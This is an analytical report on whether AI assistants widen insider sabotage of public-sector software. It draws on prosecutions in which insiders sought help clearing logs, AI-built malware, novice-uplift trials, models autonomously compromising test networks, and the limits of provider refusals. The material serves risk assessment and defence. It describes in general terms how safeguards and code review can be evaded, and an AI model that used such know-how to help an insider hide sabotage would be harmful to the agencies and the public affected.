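Every collection described so far contains only people who were caught. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) acknowledges that the incidents in CERT's collection came to light and mostly led to legal action, so the statistics leave out insiders who escaped detection.

Many organisations that catch an insider tell nobody outside, so collections of cases can miss even detected attacks. Cappelli said in Dark Reading's *Are your software developers sabotaging your company's application code* that 74% of the enterprises CERT found to have suffered an insider attack never reported it to law enforcement. In the 2005 study, organisations had notified law enforcement in 96% of the incidents. A high figure was to be expected, because the sample came largely from court records, police files and the news, but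 the difference shows that the study's 49 incidents may differ greatly from ordinary insider incidents.

Such filters can make saboteurs look less skilled than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 insiders commit sabotage, 80 of them crudely and 20 with real skill, and that organisations catch 72 of the crude ones and six of the skilled ones. Skilled insiders then make up about 8% of the 78 people in the case files, but 20% of all the saboteurs. Anyone relying on the files would underestimate how common skilled sabotage is. They would also greatly overestimate how often organisations detect it, since 14 of the 20 skilled insiders were never caught.

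Nobody knows the real numbers, and the bias may run in both directions, because employers may deal quietly with small, clumsy incidents and so keep crude cases out of the record too. A larger sample would not correct the figures on discovery. If most cases enter the record because something visibly broke, such cases will dominate the sample whatever its size.

This also makes an effect of AI hard to detect. If assistants let more people attempt sabotage, the number of recorded cases should rise, but if they mainly help insiders avoid mistakes that would have exposed them, the number could fall while the harm grew. A flat count from year to year could mean either that AI had no effect or that these two effects cancelled out.

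### How much could a lower skill barrier add?

Even without good data, arithmetic limits how much an AI assistant could increase the number of insiders capable of sabotage. Among insiders who are willing to plant hidden functionality and have the access to do it, some share c can already write the code. An assistant that completely removed the skill barrier would make all of them capable, multiplying the capable group by 1/c.

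The numbers here are invented for illustration. Among professional programmers, c might be 0.9, so the capable group could grow by a factor of about 1.1 at most. Among privileged staff who do not program, c might be 0.2, so the capable group could grow fivefold.

AI could multiply the number of non-programmers able to carry out sabotage while adding few people. If a country's public bodies had 50 willing programmers and ten willing non-programmers, perhaps 45 of the programmers and two of the non-programmers could have done it before AI. Removing the skill barrier would raise the total from 47 to 60, an increase of 28%. The number of capable non-programmers would grow fivefold, but that would add only eight people, compared with five more programmers. The overall effect depends heavily on how many non-programmers have privileged access, which is unknown.

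An assistant that helps only some of the unskilled has a smaller effect. If it enabled a quarter of the non-programmers who lacked the skill, the capable share of non-programmers would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, so the number who are capable would double instead of growing fivefold. Experiments are needed to find the actual fraction an assistant enables.

The case collections can't be used to estimate c, mainly because they, like the court cases, leave out willing insiders whom a lack of skill stopped. Among insiders who wrote and planted working code, the share able to write it is 100% by definition, whatever c was among all willing insiders. The 86% of saboteurs who held technical jobs can't be treated as the skilled share for the same reason, and also because a technical job does not guarantee programming ability.

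Insiders can also do damage with simple methods, as 61% did. An angry administrator who cannot program can still delete data, for example. If an assistant leads that person to plant code instead, the number of people planting code rises but the number of saboteurs does not. So 1/c limits the growth in people able to plant code, and sabotage overall could grow much less.

It could also be larger, because the calculation holds other factors fixed, including people's willingness and the harm each person can do. Someone with a mild grudge might not spend weeks learning a system but might spend an evening on it with an assistant. If the willing group doubled while c stayed at 0.9, the capable group would grow by a factor of about 2.2, almost entirely because more people were willing. The harm each person can do might also grow, even if c were exactly 1.

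The third is the chance of discovery. An assistant could lower it by removing the clumsy errors that used to give people away, or raise it by keeping records that become evidence against them. For experienced programmers, this probably matters more than any change in their numbers. Suppose organisations used to find 80% of planted functions before they did harm and now find 60%. The share that gets through has doubled, from 20% to 40%, while the number of programmers able to plant one has grown by only a ninth.

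## Recorded cases in which AI supplied missing knowledge

Only real cases can show what insiders ask an AI for, although invented numbers can help identify which quantities matter. US prosecutors have given an almost minute-by-minute account of how a dismissed contractor deleted dozens of government databases. The AI tool he used seems to have played a smaller part than his access did.

### The Akhter brothers

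Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and held some of their data on its servers. In 2015 both brothers had pleaded guilty to conspiring to break into computers, among other offences, and a judge had sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months and Sohaib to two years, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. The company hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. When it discovered Sohaib's conviction, it dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

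The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), which a grand jury returned that January, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The company disabled Sohaib's account at about 4.50 p.m., and he tried and failed to log in five minutes later. Muneeb's account still worked, and at 4.56 he began deleting government databases. By 5.52 he had deleted about 96, including a live Department of Homeland Security database. Many of the others held freedom-of-information records or sensitive investigative files. That evening he also copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of discrimination at work.

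The grand jury alleged that the brothers used an AI tool when they did not know the database commands they needed. Prosecutors did not name the tool or publish its answers. They quoted two questions about clearing logs, which Muneeb asked at 4.59 and 5.44 p.m.

Muneeb had been deleting data for three minutes when he asked the first of these questions, and he had already deleted the Homeland Security database. Going by the published evidence, he knew how to delete a database before he consulted the AI. The broader allegation about database commands may be based on other questions that prosecutors did not quote.

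Official accounts differ on how long the deletions took. According to the indictment, Muneeb deleted the databases within an hour, whereas the Justice Department announced in May 2026 that "the brothers" had deleted them over several hours. The indictment gives exact times, but the later announcement drew on trial evidence, so it may not simply be a loose summary. The difference has some bearing on the AI tool's role, because Muneeb would have had plenty of time to look things up over several hours but could hardly have asked about each database while deleting one every 35 seconds.

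### What the brothers admitted and what a jury found

Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The computer fraud counts are presumably the only two he faced apart from the conspiracy charge, one for damaging the computer that held the Homeland Security database and one for taking EEOC information. The wire fraud counts relate to a separate scheme, in which he used stolen passwords to get into people's email, airline and hotel accounts.

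Sohaib nearly pleaded guilty on the same day. He signed a plea agreement and a statement of facts, but when the judge asked him under oath whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he answered "no" and withdrew. At the prosecutors' request, the judge let them show the jury a redacted version of the signed statement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). On 7 May the jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms.

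None of this establishes that the brothers used AI. Using AI is not an element of any offence either of them was charged with, so Muneeb could admit the damage without conceding that an AI was asked the alleged questions. The AI allegation was part of the conspiracy charge against Sohaib, but a jury can convict someone of conspiracy without accepting every detail of how the conspirators worked. The Justice Department did not mention AI in its summary of the plea or its announcement of the verdict. The claim therefore remains an allegation, though it includes exact wording and times.

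Neither brother appears to have been sentenced by early December 2026. Sohaib faces up to 21 years, and the court originally set his sentencing for 9 September. In July, the Justice Department updated its case page to list only one upcoming sentencing hearing, on 16 December, without specifying which brother it is for, so the court may have moved Sohaib's hearing.

### Destruction without hidden functionality

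Muneeb made the deletions with permissions his account still had, and the damage was immediate. He did not add a function to a program, need to get past a colleague's review, or leave anything dormant for later. Writing code, which AI coding assistants do best, played no part in the published account.

He also seems to have already known how to program. Prosecutors allege that in the password scheme he created and used short programs to test stolen credentials on a hotel chain's website. He may have had AI help with those too, but he had a 2015 conviction for breaking into a computer, so he is a poor example of an unskilled insider whom AI made capable.

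The two questions about logs relate to another of the saboteur's needs, avoiding being caught. The company was certain to notice that 96 databases were missing, so clearing the logs could at most have made it harder to prove who was responsible. The brothers were also obvious suspects because the company had dismissed them minutes earlier. Prosecutors allege that they deleted event logs, but investigators could still reconstruct most of the hour, and the questions to the AI tool became part of the evidence.

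Sohaib could not log in and so could delete nothing himself, while his brother, whose account still worked, deleted 96 databases. They had the same employer and the same grievance, and if the indictment is right, both used the AI tool. This is only one pair of people, and Sohaib had little reason to look for another way in while his brother was already connected. Still, the case fits the earlier argument that an assistant cannot replace missing permissions, and much depended on the company having closed only one of the two accounts.

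The case also shows how many public bodies a single supplier's staff can reach. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, from 17 federal bodies led or assisted the investigation. The software handled case files and freedom-of-information requests, not payments, so the databases were perhaps less critical than a payroll or benefits system. But an account with the same rights over a pension database would have allowed the same deletions.

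### The same kind of question in a search engine

Daniel Rhyne looked for similar help without using AI. He was an infrastructure engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey and its expert on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. On 25 November 2023, somebody locked the company's administrators out of its network. Forty-four minutes later, staff received a threat by email to shut down more servers unless the company paid 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000.

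In *Criminal Complaint*, Lee (2024), the FBI agent who swore the complaint against Rhyne, traced the attack to Rhyne's laptop and company account, with help from door records and security cameras. According to Lee, Rhyne used ordinary web searches in the days before the attack to look up the commands he later used and how to clear logs. Rhyne pleaded guilty to extortion and intentional damage on 1 April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty to Crimes* (2026). He is the engineer whose 32-month sentence Townsend reported. The plea announcement does not mention the searches, so they have much the same status as Muneeb's questions.

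| | Muneeb Akhter | Daniel Rhyne |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Just dismissed by a federal contractor | Still employed at an industrial company |
| Date of the damage | 18 February 2025 | 25 November 2023 |
| Source of help | AI tool | Ordinary web searches |
| When he looked for help | During the deletions | Ten days and three days before |
| Subject of the published questions | Clearing logs | Accounts, shutting down computers, clearing logs |
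| What he wanted | To harm the company and its customers | Money |
| Result in court | Guilty plea, no reported sentence | Guilty plea, 32 months |

Rhyne was his company's specialist, and he still looked up commands. Technical staff routinely do this because few people remember the exact wording of a command they seldom use. Asking an AI tool a question is therefore weak evidence that someone lacked the skill for the task, and even weaker evidence that they would have failed without an answer.

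Clearing logs was the only subject on which both men looked for help. The AI tool probably saved a few minutes at most compared with a search engine. Those minutes could have mattered more to Muneeb than to Rhyne, who had more than a week to prepare. Muneeb was improvising and could not know when the company would notice that his account was still open. He ended up having nearly an hour, enough time for many web searches.

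An AI tool can do better than a search engine at adapting advice to the user's system and explaining why a first attempt failed. This could matter a great deal to someone working on an unfamiliar system. The published record does not show whether Muneeb got that kind of help, because the AI's replies are not public. Future comparisons between AI tools and search engines will be harder to make, since the large search engines now show AI-written answers above their ordinary results.

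Older cases suggest that a determined insider could manage without either. Lu, the Ohio developer, introduced his destructive code in 2019, before today's AI assistants were available.

### Employees who could not do the job without AI

A larger gain appears among people who use AI to get and keep technical jobs. North Korea has for years placed remote IT workers with foreign companies under false pretences to earn money for the state. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, reported that some of these workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without AI, but still passed technical interviews at reputable technology companies and kept their jobs. Earlier workers had years of specialised training, and the regime could train only a limited number of them. Anthropic believes AI has removed that limit.

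This complicates the idea that AI affects an insider's skill but not their access, because an assistant can help an unqualified person get hired into a job that comes with an account. Technical interviews are now a weaker filter against people who can't program. The earlier calculation, in which AI could multiply the capable group by at most 1/c, covered only people who already had access, not those who gained it because AI made them look competent.

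Anthropic presumably judged the workers' ability from what they asked Claude to do. Capable people ask basic questions too, as Rhyne's searches show, but relying on AI for both the code and the English that a job requires is a much stronger sign of missing skill than looking up a command. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic was describing fraud. These workers want a salary, which they would soon lose if they damaged their employer's systems. The finding shows that people with little skill can hold technical positions, but not that they have used those positions for sabotage.

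The scheme has come close to government systems. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) describes how John Kurrle, an American defence contractor with top secret clearance, let others apply for jobs under his name. They made at least 88 applications and received nine offers between June and October 2025. One of the jobs was on a generative AI project for part of the US military. During a video call to check eligibility, the company noticed that the person on screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance, and it dismissed the impostor before any work on the military contract began. The longest job anyone held under Kurrle's name lasted about three weeks.

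Kapko does not say whether these applicants used AI. The case is evidence that the scheme targets public contracts and that an ordinary identity check can stop it. An AI coding assistant does not help an applicant much in passing such a check.

### Malicious software that outsiders built with AI

Security researchers have also documented people who used AI to build malicious software without having authorised access to their targets. These cases show how AI can help people with different levels of skill, although they are not insider sabotage.

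Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) labels two of its cases "no-code malware". In one, somebody sold AI-generated ransomware, which makes a victim's data unusable until the victim pays. "No-code" implies that people obtained working programs without writing them by hand. If they also could not have written them, they are closer to the unskilled insider than Muneeb Akhter is. The label alone does not show whether they could, because skilled programmers now let AI write much of their code too.

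In the most thoroughly described case, by contrast, an AI agent did the programming while a developer set the goals and reviewed the results. In January 2026 the security company Check Point exposed VoidLink, a large, professionally built set of malicious tools for Linux computers. The company's analysts first thought that a coordinated team had spent months on it. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), the developer's own security mistakes then exposed the project's working files. One person had used a commercial AI coding tool to produce more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week.

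Check Point estimates that such a project would normally take three teams 30 weeks. One person with an AI agent completed this one in less than a week. The comparison is rough because the three teams match the imaginary teams in a plan the AI agent had drawn up, so the 30 weeks may also come from that plan rather than from experience of similar projects. Even if three teams would have needed only 10 weeks, the saving in labour would still be very large.

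VoidLink's developer already had deep security knowledge, so the AI supplied the labor of a workforce rather than expertise. That should concern an agency worried about its own senior developers, who already know the systems and mainly lack time.

Less skilled users got much less from the same technology. On the criminal forums that Check Point Research monitored, most people asked a model for malware as if using a search engine, and their efforts remained fairly basic. This suggests that AI was helping experts more than novices in early 2026. But the researchers note that the most capable people leave few traces on open forums, so no one can tell from the forums how many cases like VoidLink there are. Models have improved considerably since then, and novices may now get better results from equally simple requests. Check Point also sells protection against such threats, so it has some reason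 to stress how serious they are.

Only some of this applies to insiders. Much of an outsider's software is for getting into a network or keeping control of its machines, and an insider with a working account has less need of it. Writing a large new program is also a different task from altering an old, unpublished one, so VoidLink is at best indirect evidence that AI could help an insider plant a hidden function.

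Anthropic has since tried to measure how much AI adds in such cases. Its September 2026 report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth (Anthropic, 2026). The amount of uplift depends on whether "without AI" means with a search engine or with no help at all. Anthropic sees the greater danger in attackers who work faster and across more targets with fewer resources. That description fits VoidLink's developer better than it fits a beginner.

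### Has an insider used AI to plant a hidden function?

None of the prosecutions or reports described so far alleges that an insider used an AI assistant to write hidden functionality in public software. The Akhter case has the most similar setting, but it involved no planted code. These cases did not come from a systematic search for such allegations in court records and official reports, so one may already exist.

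Even a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence that no such case has happened, because cases take a long time to reach the public. Muneeb's deletions were obvious at once, but Justice Department prosecutors did not obtain the first indictment until November 2025, almost nine months later. Rhyne was sentenced nearly three years after his attack. Hidden functions can take far longer to surface, as Tipton's did. Programmers began to move to AI agents only during 2025, so a function that somebody planted with one that year could easily still be in place.

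The use of AI may also stay unknown after the code is found. Check Point's analysts studied VoidLink closely and thought a human team had written it until the developer's mistakes revealed otherwise. An agency that finds a hidden function in its software may never learn how the author wrote it. Prosecutors have little need to find out, because they can usually prove deliberate damage without showing which tools the person used. Even when they know that AI was used, they may not mention it, as the announcement of Sohaib's conviction shows.

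A rough calculation shows the combined effect of these gaps. Suppose organisations have so far found 30% of the functions that insiders planted with AI and report 26% of those to law enforcement, in line with Cappelli's figure that 74% of affected enterprises never did so. Suppose also that every report leads to a public case and that half of those cases mention the AI. The 30% and the half are invented. On these assumptions, each planted function has about a 4% chance of appearing in the public record as an AI case (0.3 × 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.039).

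If insiders had planted 20 such functions, the chance that none appeared in the record would be about 45%. With 100, it would be about 2%. On these assumptions, an empty record would be good evidence against 100 cases but almost none against 20. Assuming that every report leads to a public case is generous, and a more realistic rate would make an empty record even less informative.

Even a prosecution that alleged AI-written sabotage would leave open whether the defendant could have done the same with a manual and a search engine, because prosecutors only have to prove what the defendant did. In Muneeb's case, they published the exact wording of two questions and the minute he asked each one, but it is still unclear whether he needed the answers.

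## Experiments on whether AI replaces programming and security skill

Experiments can measure how much difference an AI tool makes, at least for a group of people, which court records leave unclear. Researchers recruit similar participants, give them all the same task, and randomly assign some to use an AI tool and the rest to use only ordinary resources. With enough participants, random assignment spreads skill and persistence about evenly between the groups, so the tool is the most likely explanation for any difference in results.

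### What the comparison group may use

To measure how much AI helps an insider, an experiment must give the comparison group the ordinary resources an insider would otherwise use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who answered written and coding questions in biology with AI against novices who had only normal internet access. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a large gain, but novices using it still got about four in five questions wrong.

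*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a larger trial in a real laboratory. AI did not increase the share of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks, although it helped them get further. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Still, good answers on a test do not guarantee practical success. Planting sabotage code is more like the laboratory work than the written test, because the altered program has to run.

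### Novices on security tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the most relevant trial, and the research organisation RAND ran it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half with access to leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and half without AI. The challenges formed three chains, each a complete attack on a practice system.

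Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Most of the estimates for completing a chain were not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

By a rough calculation, the trial was too small to show whether AI helped novices far more than technical people or no more at all. If the 157 people had divided evenly into novices and technical people, with and without AI, each of the four groups would have had about 39 members. The margin of error would then be about 20 points either way on an 18-point difference, and about 30 points on the gap between the 18-point and 5-point differences.

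Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not statistically significant either. Comparing only finishers also loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI enabled some slow novices to finish, their times raised the AI group's average time, and the true speed-up is larger than 2.2.

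Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skill or enough motivation to carry on. Without that help, an insider with a mild grudge might give up at that stage.

We can also use the 18 points to make a first guess at the fraction of unskilled people an assistant enables, which was missing from the earlier arithmetic. If 20 in every 100 novices could finish the easiest chain without AI (an invented figure), AI would have enabled 18 of the other 80, or a little under a quarter.

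Newer tools made that estimate out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants with a chatbot's help had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours.

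The researchers conclude that anyone able to install the agent could now do the same. This is an inference, since no novices took part in the re-test, but it seems safe for these challenges. The researchers gave simple instructions that used no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. In 2025 the AI advised and a person did the work. When an agent does the whole task, a novice and an expert who give it the same instruction should get much the same result.

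### Professional programmers on real work

Trials with professional programmers mostly measure how much AI speeds up people who can already do the job. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two such trials. In an early one, programmers using the assistant GitHub Copilot completed a small assigned task 55.8% faster. In a much larger one, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third big company, AI raised productivity by 26% on average, but junior developers accounted for most of the gain. Senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little, if at all.

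In July 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an experiment with sixteen experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them faster. The tools dated from the first half of 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

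*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
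| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both follow-up intervals include zero change, and the estimates probably understate how much AI speeds developers up. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer reported not submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR (2026) thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

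Other field experiments also disagree about whether AI tools increase the number of code changes that projects accept. Some found no significant change and another found a significant rise, according to the review in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's own rollout of these agents.

METR has since given everyone the same task and compared two AI models. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot did not include a comparison with no AI, but that comparison is getting less realistic because an insider's "other available help" now includes last year's models.

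Everyone in these trials could already program, so the speed-ups do not enlarge the group able to plant hidden functionality. That group grows when AI lets people complete tasks they would otherwise fail, and few of the trials with programmers measured how many people it helped in this way.

### Do novices gain more than experts?

The company trials and RAND's uncertain estimates both suggest that less skilled people gain more from AI. Results from NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest on the training platform Hack The Box, illustrate how hard this is to establish without random assignment. About 73% of the 120 teams that used AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 teams without them.

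Press reports drew opposite conclusions about which teams benefited most from AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reported large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The contest can't show which conclusion is right, because teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to connect an agent to the platform were probably more skilled to begin with. A team's rank also depends partly on its AI, so it is a poor measure of the team's skill without it.

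*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) studies work closer to what an insider has to do. It compares coding agents with a chatbot among 59 computer science students at two US colleges. The agents made students more productive and masked differences in their background skill, but students who used them understood the resulting code less well and found it harder to extend.

Planting a function in an old payroll program means extending code that somebody else wrote, so poor understanding of that code could be a serious handicap. It would affect anyone who relied on an agent instead of working through the code themselves, including a programmer. However, the students had an average of 5.4 years of coding experience, so the study cannot show how a support contractor with none would do.

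People who rely on AI may also misjudge its output. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers who had AI help wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it. An overconfident insider may miss mistakes in planted code, and such mistakes have exposed planted code before. But the experiment is several years old, and current models make fewer errors.

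### What models can do alone

If a model can complete a task by itself, a person who can only describe the goal may be able to use the model to achieve it. Tests of models working alone therefore measure how much skill is available to people, but not how well they would use it.

The strongest recent result comes from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help, although its builders had left no deliberate way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that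 GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that its fastest run took five hours.

With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate on this network is above about 78%, at 95% confidence. The success rate on other networks is much less certain, because all 12 attempts were on the same one.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the network had automated protection but nobody monitoring it or responding to alerts. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It still regards the result as a minimum, because more money or human guidance could have improved it.

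Skill at breaking into networks would be most useful to an insider who lacks the necessary access rights, such as a caseworker. The models started with a network connection and no login, and gained administrative control over part of the network. A highly capable agent without safeguards could perhaps do the same for a caseworker, at least on an unmonitored network, so access rights may not always limit insiders as firmly as they did in the Akhter case.

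Models have improved less at avoiding detection, which is a separate skill. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside security company Irregular reports that the model averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so some of its tests were apparently harder than Zero Energy, or hard in different ways.

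Results like these go out of date quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security task a model can reliably complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would have grown roughly tenfold between August 2025, the date of the models in RAND's trial, and December 2026. A finding that novices with 2025 chatbots mostly failed is therefore weak evidence about what novices can do now.

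### Refusals and restricted models

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which limits how much of this skill an ordinary user can get. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to extract forbidden security help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose the test requests, so the figure does not measure how often the model would refuse a real saboteur. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

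In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The researchers found that this made people less efficient. Such a delay might discourage someone acting on impulse, but probably not someone who has months to work.

Providers also restrict their most permissive models to approved users. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. According to Thesis9, OpenAI similarly lets only approved security users use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests, and it continues to monitor them.

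These schemes should keep the most capable tools away from most outsiders. They work less well against insiders, because a provider that approves an organisation cannot vouch for each of its employees. An agency's security staff are among the people most likely to get the permissive version, and they often have privileged access too.

A more basic difficulty is that a provider can see an employee's request but not whether the employee is authorized to make it. Changing how a program calculates a payment is routine maintenance if the agency ordered the change and may be sabotage if it did not, yet the request can be worded identically in both cases. Administrators also have ordinary reasons to clear logs, the subject of Muneeb Akhter's two questions. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest staff.

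High refusal rates on hacking tests are only weak evidence that an AI coding assistant would refuse to help an insider, because the provider, unlike the employer, usually does not know who is authorised to change what.

### Models that anyone can download

A provider can refuse a request, watch for misuse or close an account only while the model runs under its control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Users can also modify the model to make it refuse less often. For someone with suitable equipment, provider safeguards therefore matter only to the extent that the best closed models are better than the best downloadable ones.

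That advantage is shrinking. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind on security tasks. More recent AISI results, reported by The Decoder, put the gap at about four months on narrow tasks and about seven on simulated networks. The seven-month figure is less certain because it comes from fewer tests. If that gap held, an open-weight model could match the Zero Energy result by about mid-2027, but AISI cautions that its findings can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

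Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network in government tests, TechInformed reported. The testers had left a route into the network, given the model initial access and provided no defenders. According to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), tests by the security company XBOW showed that by August 2026 cheaper models could largely handle moderately complex tasks they had failed six months earlier. XBOW sells AI security testing, so it benefits if the subject seems urgent.

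Outside attackers are already using such models. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed lower costs for attackers partly to "cheap, capable open models". The agency added that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new.

One safeguard for a downloadable model is to leave dangerous material out of its training. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

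This method probably does even less against insider sabotage. An insider mostly needs ordinary programming skill and the ability to understand old code, and no developer could remove those abilities from a coding assistant without ruining it.

### From volunteers to people with privileged access

None of these experiments measured sabotage by a person who knows the system. The results for novices probably overstate how much AI adds to the capability of staff programmers, who mostly have the skill already. Time saved is the more relevant measure for staff programmers, and the evidence on that is mixed.

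The trials may understate how much AI helps privileged staff who do not program. RAND's novices had to learn an unfamiliar system as well as how to attack it. A database administrator already has an account and knows where the important records are, so needs to learn less from an assistant. An insider may also be more determined than a volunteer and can spread the work over months.

Other differences make sabotage harder than the tests. Participants in a practice challenge learn at once when an attempt has worked, whereas an insider may have no safe way to test a change to a live payments system. Old government programs also depend on unwritten rules, which a model cannot read. None of the trials described so far included colleagues who might question a change.

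Researchers could fill much of the gap with a trial that involves no sabotage. They could give administrators, analysts and support contractors a copy of an old benefits program and ask them to make a legitimate change to it, with or without an AI assistant. The share who produced a working change without AI would roughly estimate how many privileged staff already have the skill, and the difference between the groups would show how many more an assistant enables. To reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, the trial would need about 80 people in each group, about as many as RAND recruited in total, but all of them would need to hold privileged jobs.

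## Tests of whether reviewers find planted code

In an agency that reviews code changes, an insider who has written a hidden function still has to get a colleague to approve it. Many organisations in CERT's case collections had no such review. Where review exists, its value depends on how often reviewers notice planted code, which researchers have rarely measured.

### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer usually sees the lines a proposed change adds and removes, some of the surrounding code, the author's explanation and the results of automated tests, but not the whole program. The reviewer has to work out from these how the program will behave with the change, which is hard even when everyone is honest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their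 main difficulty.

An honest author wants mistakes found, so they answer questions and write tests that would expose errors. A saboteur wants the reviewer to miss one particular flaw and knows where it is. The reviewer has no reason to suspect a planted flaw, because almost every change is honest. Someone who treated each change as possible sabotage would approve very little and soon alienate the whole team.

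Code does not show its author's intent, so a reviewer who spots a planted flaw will probably take it for a mistake and send it back, and the author will fix it. The review has then prevented sabotage without the reviewer knowing. Experiments with ordinary security flaws are therefore relevant, but they probably overstate how well reviewers would find planted ones, since nobody designed the ordinary flaws to get past review.

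### How often people notice

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. A busy colleague approving a change to a large payroll system would probably do worse, because these reviewers had a small program and were paid specifically to look for security flaws.

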